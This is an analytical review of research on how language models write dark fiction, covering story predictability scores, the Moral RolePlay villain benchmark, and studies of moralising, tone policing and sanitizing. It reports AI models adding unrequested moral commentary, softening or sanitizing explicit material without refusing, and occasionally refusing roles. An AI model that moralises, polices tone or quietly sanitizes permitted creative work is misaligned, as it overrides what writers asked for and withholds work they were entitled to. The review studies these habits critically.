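*Experimental Narratives* (2023) found a similar tendency in stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about love between humans and humanoids. The love affairs rarely failed, and the stories usually ended with platitudes such as "love knows no boundaries".

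Nobody asked the models in either study for a bleak story, so both studies measured default behavior. A user who requests a torturer without a conscience is trying to override that default.

### Predicting the ending

In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for narrative tension, which they measure by how hard a story's ending is to predict. In their method, 100-Endings, a language model (Qwen3-32B) reads the story up to a given sentence and predicts the ending 100 separate times. It does this at each sentence between 10% and 99% of the way through. A smaller model (Qwen3-8B) compares each prediction with the real remainder of the story. The story's score is the share of wrong predictions at each point, averaged over all points.

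Suppose the predicting model has read half of the torture scene and 85 of its 100 predictions are wrong, so the score at that point is 0.85. If the torturer's hands then start to shake, and the model correctly predicts in 80 of its next 100 attempts that he will relent, the score drops to 0.2.

The researchers scored stories from *The New Yorker*, Tell Me a Story and StoryStar, the three collections that *Narrative Flattening* used. They also scored 320 stories by the ten models ranked highest on EQ-Bench, a creative writing benchmark on which Claude Sonnet 4 grades stories out of 100.

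| Source | 100-Endings, whole story | 100-Endings, last fifth | AI judge's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 | 78.6 |
| Tell Me a Story | 0.693 | 0.311 | 60.9 |
| StoryStar | 0.656 | 0.375 | 45.8 |
| Ten leading models | 0.630 | 0.215 | 81.9 |

The models' stories had the least tension of the four groups but the highest grades. They were graded slightly higher than the *New Yorker* stories, though the AI judge graded only 53 of those, and much higher than the amateurs' stories. The *New Yorker* stories were on average more than twice as long as the models', but the gap in tension remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

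EQ-Bench's 22 criteria include whether a story's darkness is well earned and whether its ending is incongruously positive. Although the AI judge was instructed to mark down misplaced cheerfulness, it gave the models an average of 80.8 and *The New Yorker* 78.4 on the eight criteria closest to tension, which include these two. Reward models may also overlook misplaced cheerfulness, since *StoryAlign* (2026) found that they tend to prefer model-written stories to human ones. If developers train on such judgements, the torturer's unrequested remorse may reduce the assistant's reward very little.

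### Low tension is not the same as mildness

A story can be predictable without being gentle, as in a noir whose hero is doomed from the first page. When Sui and colleagues compared similar genres, *The New Yorker* scored well above the models in romance (0.746 to 0.564) but just slightly above them in horror (0.680 to 0.665). The horror comparison included only five of the magazine's stories, which the researchers consider too few to interpret. Still, the results don't show models losing more tension in darker genres, which we might expect if they had learned an aversion to dark fiction.

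The measure may reflect cheerfulness as well as predictability, because the predicting model is an assistant. If Qwen3-32B tends to predict kind endings, it will often be right about stories by other assistants and wrong about human stories that end badly. The judging model, Qwen3-8B, could add to this effect because it was instructed to accept a prediction that got the characters, the type of events or the emotional arc broadly right, although the paper's main text describes a stricter standard. A vague guess that everyone is reconciled could count as correct for almost any warm ending.

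The checks against human readers were limited. Five humanities scholars rated the tension in six model-written stories, and their ratings tended to rise with the scores (a rank correlation of 0.66), but six stories are too few to rule out chance. Three of the scholars also judged individual predictions. Where two of them agreed, Qwen3-8B's output matched their judgment 68% of the time. It was least reliable late in the stories, where the gap between the models and *The New Yorker* is largest.

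The study is more useful as evidence about whether models have lost the ability to sustain tension. The researchers had models plan each story in detail before writing it, including what each scene should reveal or withhold. This raised the score for the last fifth from 0.137 to 0.340 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.185 to 0.296 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.329 to 0.443 for GPT-5.2. All three remained well below *The New Yorker*'s 0.607, but they improved without further training, so they could sustain tension better than their ordinary stories showed.

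One prompt asked for a story about a film star who hides from photographers in a Welsh bookshop, with a quiet, ambiguous ending. Without a plan, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the star and the owner exchange confidences over tea until their mutual attraction was obvious. With a plan, it had them part without acknowledging the attraction, and the distracted owner corrected a mistake in her ledger. The planned version withholds more but isn't noticeably darker. A plan might similarly delay the moment when the torturer relents without making him crueller.

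Further training can also bring out abilities that an assistant doesn't normally show. *Fabula* (2026) describes an experiment in which expert judges, reading blind, found that models fine-tuned on particular writers' work could imitate those writers' styles in short passages. It is unclear whether this works equally well for writers of very dark fiction.

### Villains who shout instead of scheming

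Yi and colleagues used a benchmark called Moral RolePlay to test directly how models portray characters. They took scenes from novels and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the characters into four moral levels. The test set has 800 characters, 200 from each level. Each model received a character profile, a scene and an instruction to perform the part as "an expert actor".

A language model then judged how faithful the performance was to the character's profile. It listed every inconsistency and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

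S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1D_m + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the severities, D_m is the largest single one, and T is the number of turns in which the character speaks. The last term compensates for the fact that longer performances have more chances to go wrong. Suppose a torturer speaks six times, and the judge deducts 4 points for unexplained remorse and 2 for giving away a secret. Then D is 6, D_m is 4, and the score is 5 − 3 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 2.5.

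| Level | Mean score | Change from the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 | |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | −0.07 |
| Egoists | 2.71 | −0.43 |
| Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 | −0.09 |

The scores fell as the characters became less moral, whether the prompt told the model that it was the character or that it was someone playing the role. Yi and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses convincing villainy. But nearly three quarters of the drop occurs when the characters become egoists, who put themselves first without necessarily wishing anyone harm.

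The characters' traits suggest why. Only 6 of the flawed-but-good characters are manipulative, compared with 135 of the egoists and 154 of the villains. None of the flawed-but-good characters are cruel, compared with 41 of the egoists and 181 of the villains. The scores therefore fell sharply when the characters became manipulative and selfish, but barely changed when 140 more of them were cruel. A strong aversion to cruelty should have produced a larger drop between the egoists and the villains.

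The penalties for individual traits also only partly support the researchers' interpretation. Negative traits had a higher average penalty (3.41) than positive ones (3.16). But the penalty for "loyal" in moral paragons (3.43) was higher than the penalty for "cruel" in villains (3.33), even though no safety policy discourages loyalty. Among villains, the highest penalties were for "loyal" (3.74), "hypocritical" (3.55) and "deceitful" (3.54). Each character has several traits, so a villain described as loyal, deceitful or cruel may have lost points for something unrelated to that trait.

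In one scene from the novel, Maeve, a manipulative fairy queen, tries to seduce Erawan, a suspicious king, to get into his tower. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, wrote the scene as a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote it as a shouting match in which Maeve insults Erawan, and he shoves her and threatens to send her back "in pieces". Claude added violence to the scene, whereas a model with a simple distaste for violence would have made it gentler than the original.

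The easiest and hardest villains follow the same pattern, with exceptions. Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive thug in *Trainspotting*, drew a penalty of 1.29, while Dr Traylor of *A Little Life*, who is cruel, cold and manipulative, drew 3.69. By this evidence, an openly aggressive torturer should be easier for a model to play than a calm one. But John Beecham of *The Alienist*, the hardest villain of all, is also violent, so violence doesn't reliably make a part easy.

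### Why scheming might be harder

Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than ordinary aggression. If so, the labels responsible may be those for honesty rather than harm. OpenAI's standard for InstructGPT treated honesty and harmlessness as separate aims, and a model trained never to mislead its users might also become reluctant to write characters who lie. The aversion would still have spread from real conversations into fiction, but it would be an aversion to deceit rather than to disturbing material.

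Scheming may also just be harder to write. A schemer has to say one thing while wanting another and keep track of what everyone else knows, whereas a villain who shouts can say what he means. Two results count slightly against this explanation. The six manipulative characters who were flawed but good drew an average penalty of 3.06, compared with 3.42 for manipulative egoists, so manipulation may be less of a problem when the character means well, though six characters are very few. Letting models reason before they answered, which might have helped with complicated schemes, didn't improve their villains either (2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without). Spies and undercover detectives would make a better test, because they deceive people for good ends. If models played them as badly as they play scheming villains, the difficulty would lie in deception rather than wickedness.

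Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Storyteller in the Model*, a literature review with no new measurements, that the problem begins in pretraining, because human writing contains more prosocial stories than villainous ones and models reproduce this imbalance. Villains are rare in the full dataset behind Moral RolePlay, at 2.6% of character portrayals. But egoists account for 27.5% and moral paragons for 23.6%, so rarity in novels cannot easily explain why models play egoists so much worse. Testing the explanation would require a base model to play the same parts, and Moral RolePlay did not include one.

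### Doubts about the villain scores

Part of the fall could come from the scoring formula, which adds 0.6 points for four extra turns. The gap between paragons and villains is 0.59 points, so this bonus alone would account for it if the heroes in the test set spoke four more times on average. Heroes often have more lines than villains, but the researchers don't report the average number of turns at each level.

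The judge's scores are also open to doubt, because the researchers report no check of them against human readers. If the AI judge is itself biased toward mild characters, it might overlook a villain's unexplained remorse, and the true gap would be larger. It did mark Claude down for Erawan's shoving and Maeve's snarling, so it doesn't treat open aggression as a substitute for villainy. It is harder to tell from the published examples how it scores unwanted kindness.

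A model's mistakes in one role can also affect another. Moral RolePlay takes its scenes from CoSER, an earlier role-playing dataset. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) reports that in CoSER's own test, the same model plays every character in a scene. Claude likewise played both Maeve and Erawan. Once its Maeve started shouting, its Erawan had a reason to shout back, and both characters lost points.

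The claim that heavily safety-trained models do worst depends mainly on the reputation of Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked 16th of 18 at playing villains, ahead of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max. With reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4.1's score fell by 0.75 from playing paragons to playing villains, compared with 0.72 for Grok 4 Fast and 0.71 for Qwen3-Max. These differences are too small to rank the models by strength of safety training, which the study did not measure.

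Finally, Yi and colleagues give no separate count of refusals. They intended the actor prompt to distinguish refusals from weak performances, but a model that declined to play Joffrey could have lost points on the same scale as one that played him badly. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which asked models to adopt 275 roles, has a similar problem because its label "no role-playing" covers both refusing a role and failing to take it on.

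### Stories that state their moral

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of newer models, does count refusals. The researchers collected 10,272 published short stories and had Gemini 2.5 Flash infer a writing prompt from each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote stories from those prompts. Gemini 3 Flash also scored all the stories, including its own, on 304 features of plot, character and structure.

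The models refused only 24 of 51,360 requests, or about one in 2,100, so any mildness in response to prompts like these would have to come from how the models write. However, the prompts may have been milder than the stories they were based on. If Gemini summarised a torture story as an encounter between a prisoner and a guard, the five models were never asked to write about torture.

The stories from all five models stated their themes and morals more openly than the human stories did. The human stories more often left the protagonist's choices morally ambiguous, and events in Claude's stories escalated unusually little. Because the models come from five developers, their shared tendency to spell out morals is unlikely to come from one company's content policy. It could come from similar preference training, similar pretraining data or training on one another's output.

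*Fabula* cites research from 2024 in which writers had already criticised models for "overly moralistic and predictable endings". *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) may help to explain such endings. It compared characters in human stories with characters in stories by eight models. The models' characters were more likely to change during a story and to stand for something beyond themselves, which the researchers connect with takeaway lessons. A torturer who repents both changes and teaches a lesson. If models give most of their characters an arc like this, the baker who loves his bread would probably learn something too, and the torturer's remorse need not be a response to his cruelty.

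### Moral commentary during co-writing

In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, Li, Qu and Chang (2026) looked for similar habits in conversations about writing. They held 24 sessions with Gemini 3 Flash, each about a folktale, poem, children's book or novel. Half were on sensitive subjects (a serial killer, a narcissist or a virus) and half on harmless ones (people who age backwards, a book that rewrites itself or making breakfast).

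In each session, the researchers sent the model fixed messages that might provoke particular habits. To test for moralising, they told it they wanted the hero to realise that lying was the only way to save the day. To test for tone policing, which they define as moderating the writing's emotional register, they asked for a character's dialogue in slang. All three researchers then judged every session and decided by majority.

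The researchers found tone policing in 5 of the 24 sessions (20.8%) and moralising in 6 (25%). Moralising occurred in 5 of the 12 sessions on harmless subjects but only 1 of the 12 on sensitive subjects. We might expect the opposite from a model with an aversion to dark material. The researchers suggest that Gemini was more cautious and brief on sensitive subjects, which left less room for commentary.

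The difference could easily be chance. If the six sessions with moralising had fallen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. A model can also soften a serial killer without commenting on him, so a lack of moralising doesn't show that the story was dark. The tone policing figure is even weaker evidence about dark fiction, because a request for slang isn't a request for anything disturbing. Tone policing occurred in half of the folktale sessions but in at most one of the six sessions for any other form, so Gemini may just have been responding to the mismatch between slang and folktales.

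### Softening without a refusal

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) offers a better way to separate these behaviours. The study had models summarise and translate material from criminal cases, then used AI judges to identify responses that refused, contained a disclaimer, moralised or were "sanitized", meaning that the model did the task but deliberately left out or softened the explicit details. A refusal could not also count as sanitized. The study concentrated on refusals and disclaimers and set the other two labels aside.

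Sanitizing is easier to recognise in a translation than in a new story, because a judge can compare the translation with the original. A new torture scene has no original, so a judge can't tell whether the model softened it or imagined it that way. Researchers could instead have a model translate or retell dark scenes written by people. If a torturer hums in the original but hesitates in the retelling, the model has changed the tone. The model might still write new scenes differently, but researchers could at least count the changes in the retellings.

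Even an accurate count would not identify the cause. *SHARD* (2026), a recent safety training method, includes written rules for making requests safer. One rule, which covers literary requests among others, calls for "converting graphic sexual detail into neutral, non-arousing, clinical, or highlevel language". A model trained on this rule could write a tame love scene without refusing, so the softening could come from a written policy, as it could with OpenAI's safe-completion method. The rule concerns sex, so it would explain a softened torturer only if training had spread its effect to other subjects.

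None of these studies compared the torturer with the baker in equally intense scenes. That comparison would help distinguish a selective aversion from general flattening, but it would not show whether any aversion came from harmlessness labels, helpfulness labels or gentle example stories.
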